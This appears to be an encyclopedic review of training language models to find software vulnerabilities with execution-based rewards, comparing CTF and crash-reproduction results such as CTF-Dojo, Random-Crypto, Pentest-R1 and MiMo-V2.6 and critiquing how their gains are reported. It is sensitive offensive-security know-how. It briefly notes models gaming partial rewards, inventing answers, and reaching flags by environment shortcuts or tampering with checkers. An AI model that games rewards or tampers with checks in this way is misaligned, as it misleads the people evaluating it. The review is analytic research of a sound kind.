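# Reported gains from execution-rewarded training of vulnerability-finding models

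## What execution-rewarded training is and what its results measure

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read its data or take control of it. Security researchers look for such errors by reading code and by running programs on unusual inputs. In the past few years they have also used language models that can run commands on a computer. Early studies tested general-purpose models as released, while later ones train models for the task. In execution-rewarded training, a program runs the model's attempts, and the outcome (such as a recovered password-like string, a crash or administrator access) determines what the model learns from.

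The approach suits security because a computer can often check the result without a human judge. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) set up interactive coding as a reinforcement learning environment in *InterCode*, where each finished task earns a reward between 0 and 1. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *NYU CTF Bench* that a model could attempt security puzzles repeatedly, with success as the signal for improvement.

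Researchers use the outcome in two ways. Execution-filtered fine-tuning is supervised training on only those recorded attempts that succeeded in execution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeatedly samples attempts from the current model and raises the probability of those that an automatic check accepts. The attempts look much the same in both methods.

### One attempt from start to finish

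The most common training task is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 658 of these challenges from pwn.college, a teaching archive at Arizona State University, for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. Each challenge runs in its own container, an isolated software environment that a script can reset.

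The model receives the challenge description and access to the container. Since a language model only produces text, it also needs a scaffold, a program that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Papers often call this a harness, which *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) defines as the runtime layer that turns a language model into an executable agent.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that such a scaffold runs. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the memory, and then the model takes its next turn. The *Cybench* agent's memory holds the opening prompt and the last three responses with their outputs. Zhuo and colleagues stop an attempt after 40 turns. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its commands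 and their outputs.

At the end, a checker compares the model's answer with the correct flag. The model must not be able to read that flag directly, so in Cybench challenges that involve a server, the files available to the model contain a dummy flag and only the server holds the real one.

Crash reproduction follows the same loop, but the model's final output is a file, called a proof-of-concept input (PoC), that triggers a known and described vulnerability when a real program reads it. The model has the program's source code to work from. A small driver program called the fuzz harness, which is separate from the harness around the model, feeds the PoC to the code under test. The benchmark's builders compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory.

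In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the model submits its input through a script, sees the exit code and the program's output, and may revise and resubmit. The paper describes one successful attempt in which the model searched the source code for the function in the description, found a sample file in the right format and built an altered version of it. The first version did not crash the program, but it did crash after a further small change to the file.

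### How the outcome becomes a learning signal

Execution-filtered fine-tuning is the simpler method. Zhuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder on their challenges and obtained 1,006 successful trajectories across 274 of them. They kept at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and applied a length limit, which left 486. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to reproduce those trajectories. This is also distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the flag check is only one source of any gains in the smaller models.

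The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Before then, developers commonly scored a model's answers with a second model trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the second model with a verification function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. For security tasks, the function checks a flag, a crash or a user's privileges.

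A reward must still become a change in the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparing attempts at the same task with one another. The current model makes a group of attempts, the checker scores each, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

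Suppose a model makes four attempts at a challenge and one recovers the flag. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the failed ones less likely. The table gives the other cases that matter.

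| Successes in a group of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard task therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. One further term in the algorithm limits how much a single update can change the model, and another penalizes drift from a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model's outputs more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

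The training signal is coarse because every token (word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage. A sensible command in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely, along with the mistake that followed it. Training can distinguish the useful steps from the rest only over many attempts.

When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, therefore drops these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Xiaomi's language-model team does the same in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), where reinforcement learning on crash reproduction uses groups of 16 attempts.

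Larger groups help with hard tasks, but only up to a point. If a model solves a task once in 20 attempts, a group of four attempts contains no successes about 81% of the time, and a group of 16 about 44% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more attempts on harder ones. For a vulnerability-finding model, the reward therefore mostly strengthens what the base model can already do occasionally. Tasks it never solves contribute nothing directly, although skills learned on other tasks may carry over to them.

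The two methods also differ in where their trajectories come from. Filtered fine-tuning usually uses a fixed set, while reinforcement learning generates new ones as the model changes. DeepSeekMath isolates this factor in mathematics experiments with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model at first did as well as fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model, but later fell clearly behind. Security tasks take many more steps, and one reason *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* gives for using RLVR is that pure imitation is weak in multi-step work, where the agent drifts into situations that its examples do not cover.

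### Flags, crashes and root access

A recovered flag shows that the model solved a complete puzzle, one whose author planted the weakness and knew that a solution existed. Many challenges also have little to do with attacking a program. The categories include cryptography, forensics (recovering data from files and network records), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), web security and binary exploitation, which is the closest to memory errors in real software. In the test sets as Zhuo and colleagues use them, binary exploitation accounts for 2 of 91 challenges in InterCode-CTF, 38 of 192 in NYU CTF Bench and 2 of 40 in Cybench. A model could therefore improve its flag rate a good deal without getting any better at finding memory errors. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), for example,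 describes a model trained with GRPO only on generated cryptography puzzles.

A reproduced crash involves an error that arose naturally in real software. But the model usually starts with a description of the error, so the task omits much of the work of finding it. A crash also shows only that an input reaches the faulty code, and an attacker would need to do more to gain control. Wang and colleagues leave exploitation to future versions of their benchmark because testing it requires finer checks than a sanitizer provides.

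A working exploit, or root access (full administrative control of a Linux machine), shows that the model obtained something an attacker would want. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* uses root access as its reward because the environment can verify it directly as a yes-or-no result. The task starts after the attacker has gained a foothold on the machine, so the success rate doesn't cover the initial break-in. Each of the three outcomes covers a different part of the work, so a gain of ten percentage points on one is not equivalent to the same gain on another.

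### The main test sets

Yang and colleagues built InterCode-CTF from 100 challenges on picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Later studies often use fewer than 100 tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) excludes some unsolvable tasks, and Zhuo and colleagues omit nine that they could not set up.

NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017–2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual security competition. Shao and colleagues started from a pool of 568 and checked by hand that each of the 200 still worked. The challenges are at university level, span six categories, and come from both the qualifying rounds and the finals.

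For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues took 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They grade difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

CyberGym is the main test of crash reproduction, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs and records the crashes, and nearly all are memory errors in C or C++ code. In the standard task, the model receives a short description of the vulnerability and the unpatched source code, which has a median of 1,117 files. The model succeeds if its proof-of-concept input (PoC) crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one, though this differential test can misjudge some inputs.

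A single model's scores can vary widely across these tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most capable general models in early 2025, scored 86.8% on InterCode-CTF, 18.2% on NYU CTF Bench and 30.0% on Cybench in a study by Zhuo and colleagues. Its score on CyberGym was about 12%, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different scaffolds, but even within the first, the model scored higher on the professional-level Cybench than on the university-level NYU CTF Bench, so a test's nominal level is a poor guide to how hard a model will find it.

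### The parts of a claimed gain

A published gain is the difference between two success rates. Its meaning depends on the base model, the training, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the test set and the success rule. For example, Zhuo and colleagues report raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 22.0% to 31.9%. They trained it on 486 trajectories from stronger models, ran it in a scaffold called EnIGMA+ with a limit of 40 turns, gave it three attempts per task, and counted captured flags across 323 challenges from three test sets.

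The base model matters because the same training data can help one model more than another. Those 486 trajectories added 9.9 points to the 32-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points to each of the two smaller models. The scaffold can also change a score without any training. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4 see the results of its database queries and try again, for up to ten turns, its success rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7%. A trained model and its base model must therefore be run with the same scaffold and limits to isolate the effect of training.

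Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, and it rises with k even if the model stays the same. Avg@k is the mean success rate over k attempts per task, and it estimates pass@1. Zhuo and colleagues report pass@1 and Muzsai and colleagues report pass@8, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

The size of the gain depends partly on how scores are averaged across test sets. The 9.9-point figure weights each challenge equally, and more than half of the challenges come from NYU CTF Bench, where the improvement was smallest. The same scores would give a gain of 11.9 points if each test set were weighted equally.

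Two studies of seemingly identical tasks can define success differently. CyberGym compares how a PoC behaves on the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program. MiMo-V2.6's checker doesn't use the fixed version and requires the crash to match the type and location in the original sanitizer report, so a PoC that passes one test may fail the other.

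## Reported gains on capture-the-flag challenges

In the summer of 2025, three research groups reported gains from training models on CTF challenges. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attempts at their CTF-Dojo challenges. Muzsai and colleagues applied GRPO to cryptography challenges generated by Random-Crypto. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues trained a model on written walkthroughs and then on live challenges. In 2026, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues reported in *unix-ctf* that they had used GRPO on generated tasks that require a model to find a flag in a Unix system.

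The table lists the designs and the main results, with all scores in percent. Two figures before an arrow are conflicting baselines from the same study. Two figures after an arrow come from different versions of the training.

| Study | Base model | Training data | Method | Scaffold and attempts in testing | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 486 successful trajectories | Execution-filtered fine-tuning | EnIGMA+, 40 turns, pass@1 | Average of three test sets (32B): 20.3 or 22.0 → 31.9 |
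| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Generated cryptography challenges, easy ones only | GRPO | Python tool, up to four calls, pass@8 | Own test set: 10 or 35 → 88 or 90; picoCTF: 7 or 10 → 8 or 18 |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Over 500 walkthroughs, then InterCode-CTF | GRPO in two stages | Kali Linux shell, 15 or 30 turns, pass@3 | Cybench: 7.5 → 15.0; AutoPenBench: 3.0 → 24.2 |
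| Bradway and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Generated Unix tasks | GRPO, with or without a short supervised stage | Own shell scaffold, 18 or 20 turns, one attempt | Own test set: 11.6 → 27.6 or 43.6; InterCode-CTF: 23 → 32 or 23 |

On Cybench, the 8-billion-parameter model of Kong and colleagues scores 15.0% on pass@3, and the CTF-Dojo model of the same size scores 10.0% on pass@1. The two models can't be ranked by these scores, even though both were tested on Cybench, because they were allowed different numbers of attempts.

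### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

The CTF-Dojo challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and Zhuo and colleagues removed any that also appear in the test sets. A language model wrote the containers' configuration files, and 650 of the 658 containers passed automatic checks in three separate runs. The Qwen3 models learned only from successful attempts by two larger models and made no attempts of their own during training, so the method is execution-filtered fine-tuning. Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a next step.

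Their results by model size and test set are as follows, in percent:

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 53.8 | 0.8 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 14.2 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.0 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 18.6 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 20.3 → 31.9 |

The gain of "up to 11.6%" in the paper's abstract comes from the bottom row. But Zhuo and colleagues also give 22.0% as the untrained 32B model's average, which reduces the gain to 9.9 points. The averages probably differ because of the number of InterCode-CTF tasks. Sixty solved tasks are 60.0% of the original 100 but 65.9% of the 91 that Zhuo and colleagues used, and using 65.9% brings the average to 22.0%. The same correction lowers the 14B model's gain from 7.1 to 5.6 points. For the 32B model, 9.9 points is therefore the better figure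 to quote, although the abstract published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives 11.6.

By the corrected count, the 32B model solved 71 of 323 challenges before training and 103 after. Of the 32 additional solves, 16 are in InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level set, 11 are in NYU CTF Bench, and 5 are in Cybench. The model still fails about nine in ten of the NYU challenges after training.

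The title *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities* somewhat overstates the experiment's focus, because most of what the models imitated had little to do with memory errors. The two larger models together solved 274 of the training challenges, including 141 in cryptography but only 20 in binary exploitation, although CTF-Dojo contains 163 binary exploitation challenges. The filter worsened this imbalance, because a challenge enters the training set only if one of the larger models can solve it. Without hints, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 37.1% of the cryptography challenges and 12.0% of the binary exploitation challenges.

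*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo verifies a trajectory only by its flag, so nobody examines the path to the flag before the trajectory becomes training data. A model could therefore learn as readily from an attempt that found the flag through a shortcut in the environment as from one that solved the puzzle.

### Hints, varied environments and the choice of teacher

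Successful attempts were scarce. The two larger models each tried every challenge six times, and together they solved many challenges only once in twelve attempts. Zhuo and colleagues used two techniques to get more successful attempts.

One technique was to give the model a hint from a write-up, a human player's account of how they solved the challenge. The researchers collected 8,361 write-ups from the website CTFtime and matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges, or 23%. They removed flags from the write-ups before using them, and removed the write-ups from the finished trajectories. The trajectories used for training therefore contain solutions produced with advance knowledge of the method, but not the source of that knowledge.

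Across six models, write-ups raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. Qwen3-Coder rose from 23.9% to 32.5%, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 rose only from 30.4% to 33.9%. Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the six, had the largest relative gain, from 12.9% to 21.1%.

The other technique varied the environment between attempts by changing port numbers and file paths, adding irrelevant code and generating new flags. With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges in varied environments and 169 in fixed ones, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 and 156. Zhuo and colleagues attribute part of the gain to accidental repairs, since automatic configuration sometimes produces a broken environment and a new configuration may work.

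Both comparisons measure how many training challenges the larger models solved. Neither compares the test scores of models trained with and without the extra data, so the paper's conclusion that write-ups are crucial for training goes beyond the evidence. More successes plausibly help, since test scores rose almost linearly as the number of trajectories grew from zero to 486. But models may learn less from trajectories that depend on a hint than from those that do not.

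Zhuo and colleagues compared trained models to test the choice of teacher. The 32B model reached 29.4% with trajectories from Qwen3-Coder alone, 31.3% with those from DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone and 31.9% with both. The combination was also best for the two smaller models, by about one percentage point. The researchers credit the diversity of the teachers, but the combined set also contains more trajectories than either part, and for the 32B model its advantage over DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone is two challenges out of 323. Another training set, Cyber-Zero, brought the same base model to 33.4% without running any challenges, though it needed 9,464 trajectories.

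### Generated puzzles and their transfer to other tests

Existing competitions supply a limited number of challenges, but a generator can produce as many as training requires, at a difficulty that suits the model. The model may become good at the generator's challenges and little else, so scores on outside tests matter more than scores on the generator's own.

Random-Crypto covers 50 types of cryptographic weakness. For each challenge it picks a type, chooses random parameters, encrypts a random flag and adds a short story from a language model. Muzsai and colleagues generated 5,000 challenges for training and checked another 50 by hand to use as a test set. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 250 steps, with eight attempts at each of four challenges per step. In each attempt the model could run Python code up to four times.

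A correct flag earned a reward of 1.0. The model also earned 0.2 for a valid request to run code, 0.5 for code that ran without error and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so an attempt could earn 0.8 without solving the challenge. Such partial rewards give the algorithm a way to compare attempts when every attempt in a group fails, but they can also steer training away from finding flags. In early experiments with harder challenges, correct flags were so rare that the model learned to earn only the formatting and code-running rewards, so Muzsai and colleagues limited training to easy challenges.

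Early in training, the model often wrote suitable code but then invented an answer instead of waiting for the output. The share of code that ran without error rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50. The share of attempts that recovered the flag grew gradually over the whole run, from 10% to 30%. Better tool use, which the model learned early, thus accounts for part of the final gain, but the solve rate kept rising afterwards.

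On the generator's own test, the model trained without hints reached a pass@8 of 88%. That is a gain of 53 points over the 35% baseline in the paper's introduction, or 78 points over the 10% baseline in its results tables. The 10% comes from all 50 test challenges, which range from easy to hard, but Muzsai and colleagues describe the scores after training as results on the easy subset. If that description is right, some of the 78 points come from easier questions. The training record supports this reading, because the untrained model already succeeded in about 10% of individual attempts at easy challenges, and eight attempts at that rate would usually give a pass@8 well above 10%. The 53-point gain, which is still large, is the safer figure.

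Muzsai and colleagues also report Maj@8, the share of challenges that the model solves in at least five of eight attempts. Training without hints raised it from 2% to 24%, while training with hints, either throughout or for roughly the first half, raised it to 14%. The version trained without hints solved 88% of the challenges at least once, but it solved only about a quarter of all the challenges in most of its attempts.

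Transfer to outside challenges was much weaker. The researchers tested the agent on 120 picoCTF challenges in six categories. Of these, 95 come with files, such as compiled programs, network recordings and images, that the agent could not process efficiently. The reported scores still cover all 120 challenges, since a score of 18% would be impossible on the other 25 alone, where each challenge would count for four percentage points.

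With hints throughout or in the first half of training, pass@8 rose from 10% to 18%, or from about 12 challenges to about 22. The results table implies a lower baseline of 7%, or about 8 challenges. Without hints in training, the model reached 8%, one point above that baseline. Muzsai and colleagues do not separate the tasks with files from those without, so it is unclear whether the agent solved most of the 25 accessible tasks or found ways around the missing file support. A low ceiling on scores may have hidden some of the transfer. The version with the most consistent results on the generator's own puzzles also transferred least, which is a reason not to infer general skill from the 88%.

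A third test, 135 multiple-choice questions on cryptography, provides little additional evidence. One version of the training raised pass@8 from 4% to 19%, and the other two had no effect. Each question has four to eight options. If one option is correct, eight random guesses would succeed at least 65% of the time, so these scores probably reflect whether the model gave a usable answer more than what it knew.

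Bradway and colleagues built a puzzle generator in which Claude Opus 4.7 invented ways to hide a flag using Unix features that have no close equivalent in ordinary programming, such as extra attributes attached to a file. A script then checked that the flag did not appear anywhere in readable form and that a known command recovered it. The resulting library contains 155 techniques. The tasks contain no software vulnerability, so a higher score means greater fluency with the operating system. That fluency is useful in security work, and the researchers withheld the library because it could help others train offensive agents.

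Each training container held eight flags, so attempts in a group could differ in how many they found even when none found them all. The model earned 15 points for each flag and lost one point for each turn and each wrong answer. Training consisted of 40 batches of 64 attempts.

The 225 test tasks used 15 techniques that were excluded from training. Qwen3-8B solved 11.6% of the tasks before training and 27.6% after GRPO. In another run, Bradway and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 492 successful trajectories from Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach it the scaffold's format, and then applied GRPO. That model solved 43.6%. They do not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, so part of the 32-point gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

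The order reversed on InterCode-CTF, where the model trained with GRPO alone went from solving 23 of the 100 tasks to solving 32, while the one with the extra fine-tuning stayed at 23. Training also changed which tasks the models solved. The GRPO-only model went from 1 to 6 of the 15 forensics tasks, which often depend on the kind of knowledge the generator teaches. Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it resembles the Random-Crypto result in that the version that does best on the generator's own tasks need not do best elsewhere.

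The gain of nine tasks is also small compared with the effect of the scaffold. The same untrained Qwen3-8B scores above 40% on InterCode-CTF with the scaffold and 40-turn limit used by Zhuo and colleagues, but 23% here.

### Walkthroughs before live challenges

Kong and colleagues addressed the shortage of training tasks by using walkthroughs written by experts instead of generated puzzles. They collected more than 500 from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two practice platforms, and extracted the commands and their outputs. A language model then wrote a plausible thought to go before each command. After manual proofreading, the dataset had about 14,000 steps.

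Both training stages use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but only one rewards execution. The offline stage is closer to imitation. The model predicts the expert's next command and earns 1.0 for an exact match and less for a partial match. The predicted command is never run, so a different command that would have worked just as well earns little or nothing.

In the online stage, the model works on InterCode-CTF challenges for up to eight turns each. It receives a reward of 1.0 for finding the flag, 0.1 for each valid command that runs successfully, and -0.1 for each command that fails. Because the model trained on InterCode-CTF, Kong and colleagues tested it on Cybench and AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks (simulated attacks on computer systems) that range from simple exercises to known real-world vulnerabilities.

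They also trained versions with only one of the stages, so readers can see what the execution reward added. The table converts their pass@3 percentages into numbers of solved tasks.

| Training | AutoPenBench (of 33) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| GRPO on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| GRPO on live challenges | 3 | 4 |
| GRPO on walkthroughs, then on live challenges | 8 | 6 |

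On Cybench, training on live challenges helped the model solve one more task, whether or not it had trained on walkthroughs first. The headline result, a doubling from 7.5% to 15.0%, is an increase of three tasks, two of which came from training on walkthroughs alone. On AutoPenBench, training on live challenges added two solved tasks by itself and five after the walkthroughs. Kong and colleagues interpret this as synergy between the stages. The walkthroughs may have taught the model enough to succeed occasionally on live challenges, which would have given GRPO successes to reinforce in the online stage. The differences are too small to confirm either the synergy or this explanation.

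On AutoPenBench, the model finished eight times as many tasks, but the share of intermediate steps it completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. Kong and colleagues note that an agent may reach the goal by a route that skips the listed steps. On Cybench, the fully trained model used 31% less text than the base model, so its higher score did not come from longer attempts.

### Results since 2025

CTF challenges have since become one part of larger training programmes. In *Feyospace-v1*, for example, Li, W and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 164,269 verified trajectories from several kinds of security and coding task. They report an average improvement of 10.49% across a pool of CTF test sets.

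The most capable general models have since far surpassed the scores in this section. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes an evaluation published in February 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested models on public challenges for high-school and university students. The best models solved nearly all of the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones, which imitate real-world exploitation. The 2025 results are therefore most useful as evidence of how much training could add to small open models at that time, but they are out of date as a guide to what language models can do in a CTF competition.

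## Reported gains in reproducing crashes in real software

Scores for reproducing crashes have risen as steeply as those on CTF challenges. In the original CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues found that the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which has ties to Fudan University, reported in *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) that the university's Whitzard agent had reached 91.2% by August 2026 and ranked second on the official leaderboard.

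In 2026, three groups published CyberGym scores for models they had trained partly on crash reproduction, along with earlier scores for comparison. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* used crashes as a reward in reinforcement learning. Feyospace-v1 (Li and colleagues) and *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used execution to select recorded attempts for supervised training. Xiaomi reported the largest rise, from 40.0% to 94.0%, but compared two generations of a product. The fine-tuning studies compared each trained model with its own starting point, so their smaller gains are better evidence of what training adds.

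*Mastermind* (2026) also applies GRPO to CyberGym tasks, but it trains only a planner that directs other, unchanged models.

### Crash reproduction in MiMo's reinforcement learning

MiMo-V2.6 comes in two sizes. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active per token, and Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active.

Xiaomi's team chose crash reproduction for the cybersecurity training because OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, far more than are available for any other kind of security task. The reward also had to be consistent and require little compute. Large C and C++ projects can contain dozens of reachable crashes, so the checker matches the crash's type and location.

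The model gets more help during this training than in the standard CyberGym task. The description, taken from the original sanitizer report, states the exact error type and the function in which the crash must occur. The model also receives the compiled program, which it can run under a debugger, whereas CyberGym provides only the source code. Xiaomi's team argues that this is closer to how human researchers work.

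Cybersecurity made up 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks. Coding made up 68%, visual design 13%, general tool use 12% and following long contexts 3%. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so a 4% share is about 63 crash tasks and 1,000 attempts per step. The team charts 30 steps, which would make about 30,000 attempts at crash reproduction. Reinforcement learning on all the tasks cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

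### Two generations of MiMo compared

The published results compare the new models with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the previous large model. Three of the tests measure crash reproduction: CyberGym; MiMo Cyber Bench, which is Xiaomi's own test; and SEC Bench Pro, a public benchmark in which the model must reproduce complex vulnerabilities from bug reports. All scores are percentages.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
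|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as corrected by Xiaomi | 40.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | 0.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 66.3 | 47.5 |

To measure the effect of the cybersecurity training, Xiaomi's team would need scores for the same model with and without it. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is an older model, and several other things changed between the two versions.

Before reinforcement learning, the new models went through mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and later refinement. This stage used recorded agent work in coding, research and other areas, and extended the amount of text the models can handle to a million tokens. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the team ran reinforcement learning on all the task types together. The team then used distillation to combine the abilities of several specialized teacher models. The scores in the table come from the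 models after this last stage.

Most of a gain between model generations can come from stages before reinforcement learning, as Xiaomi's coding results show. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, the old Pro model scored 19.0. The new one scored 58.4 when reinforcement learning began and 72.6 when it ended, so about 39 of the 54 points gained came before reinforcement learning. The split for crash reproduction could be quite different, since the mid-training data emphasized coding.

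Scores also rose sharply on tests unrelated to vulnerabilities. Between the two Pro models, AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across several applications, rose from 16.0 to 53.1, and Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 1.5 to 34.9. A model that is generally better at long tasks, using tools and recovering from errors should also reproduce more crashes, even without training on that task.

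Xiaomi's team reports that both models improved steadily on MiMo Cyber Bench during the reinforcement learning run, which is some evidence that the training helped. But the run included many more coding tasks than crash tasks, and the coding tasks also require a model to read unfamiliar code and test its changes, so the improvement combines the effects of both. A second run without the crash tasks would separate them. The team did train Flash on coding tasks alone, in an experiment on grading methods, but used that experiment to study coding performance.

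### The corrected test and the starting score of zero

Xiaomi's CyberGym scores come from a modified version of the benchmark. The team considers some of the standard environments flawed and corrected them using the method behind its own training tasks. Its complaints include that CyberGym can reject a valid input when the developers' patch did not fully fix the bug, and that some descriptions are wrong or too broad to identify a particular error.

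Removing faulty tasks makes a score more meaningful but also raises the score a capable model can reach. The method includes a different checker, more exact descriptions and access to the compiled program, and the team does not say which of these it also used in the test. More exact descriptions or access to the compiled program would make the tasks easier, so 94.0% cannot be ranked above Whitzard's 91.2%.

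The corrected test also no longer separates the two new models. Flash is 1.1 points ahead of Pro, or about 17 tasks if the test still has all 1,507. On SEC Bench Pro, where scores are further from the maximum, Pro leads by almost 19 points. SEC Bench Pro is probably the best of the three benchmarks for judging the change between generations, because it is public and Xiaomi reports no corrections to it. Pro's gain there is still very large, at 48.6 points.

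The old Pro model's score of 0.0 on MiMo Cyber Bench is odd. Its scores on the other two tests show that it can reproduce crashes, so it should have solved at least a few tasks. The test's difficulty alone does not convincingly explain the score, because Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model with no special training, scores 5.7% on a reduced version, although that version may be easier.

Xiaomi's team may have selected tasks that the old model had failed. Developers often do this to keep a test or training set difficult, and Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that existing models could already solve. Such selection would guarantee the old model a score of zero, so almost any other model would appear to improve. Alternatively, the old model may have been incompatible with the test's tools or output format, which would make every attempt fail regardless of the model's skill. Either way,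 the new scores of 80.2% and 77.2% are informative on their own, but the 80-point difference from the old score is a poor measure of learning.

### Fine-tuning on verified attempts

Li and colleagues, who describe themselves as an independent team of seven, trained Feyospace-v1 with execution-filtered fine-tuning alone. They have begun reinforcement learning on the same models, but the published scores do not include it.

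The largest part of the data began as 343,214 public vulnerability records. After removing duplicates, the team could recover enough of the affected software to attempt a reconstruction for 119,732 records, and 69,854 of these became working environments. In each one, the model has to find the faulty component and write a PoC. The team kept an environment only if a test input produced the same result after repeated resets and, where a fixed version was available, did not produce that result in the fixed version. The records also cover web applications and network services, so the training tasks are more varied than CyberGym's.

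The team added 9,312 CTF environments, 12,993 based on past Linux kernel fixes, and smaller sets for exploit writing and hardware devices. Stronger models attempted each environment up to three times. About a sixth of the trajectories in the final training set come from ordinary programming tasks.

Before a successful trajectory could enter the training set, a language model examined it for leaked answers, tampering with the checker and claims that the record did not support. This audit accepted 85% of these trajectories, rejected 6% and marked 9% for further review. It goes further than CTF-Dojo's flag check, but it depends on another model's judgment.

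Yang and colleagues took a similar approach with a single, larger model, OpenAegis. Their tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, ARVO (a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities) and public vulnerability records. They also trained the model to write patches and answer security questions. The teacher was GLM 5.2, an open general-purpose model. It worked from written instructions that set out a general procedure for analysing a vulnerability by inspecting the code, trying inputs and checking the evidence. OpenAegis does not receive these instructions when it is tested.

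The table gives the CyberGym results of both studies in percent. In the model names, a label such as 35B-A3B means 35 billion total parameters, with 3 billion active per token.

| Trained model | Starting model | Before → after | Gain in points | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feyospace-s0 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75 → 51.29 | 41.54 | 4 hours |
| Feyospace-s1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51 → 63.24 | 8.73 | 4 hours |
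| Feyospace-s2 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07 → 50.07 | 21.00 | 4 hours |
| OpenAegis | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 29.6 → 58.1 | 28.5 | 1 hour |

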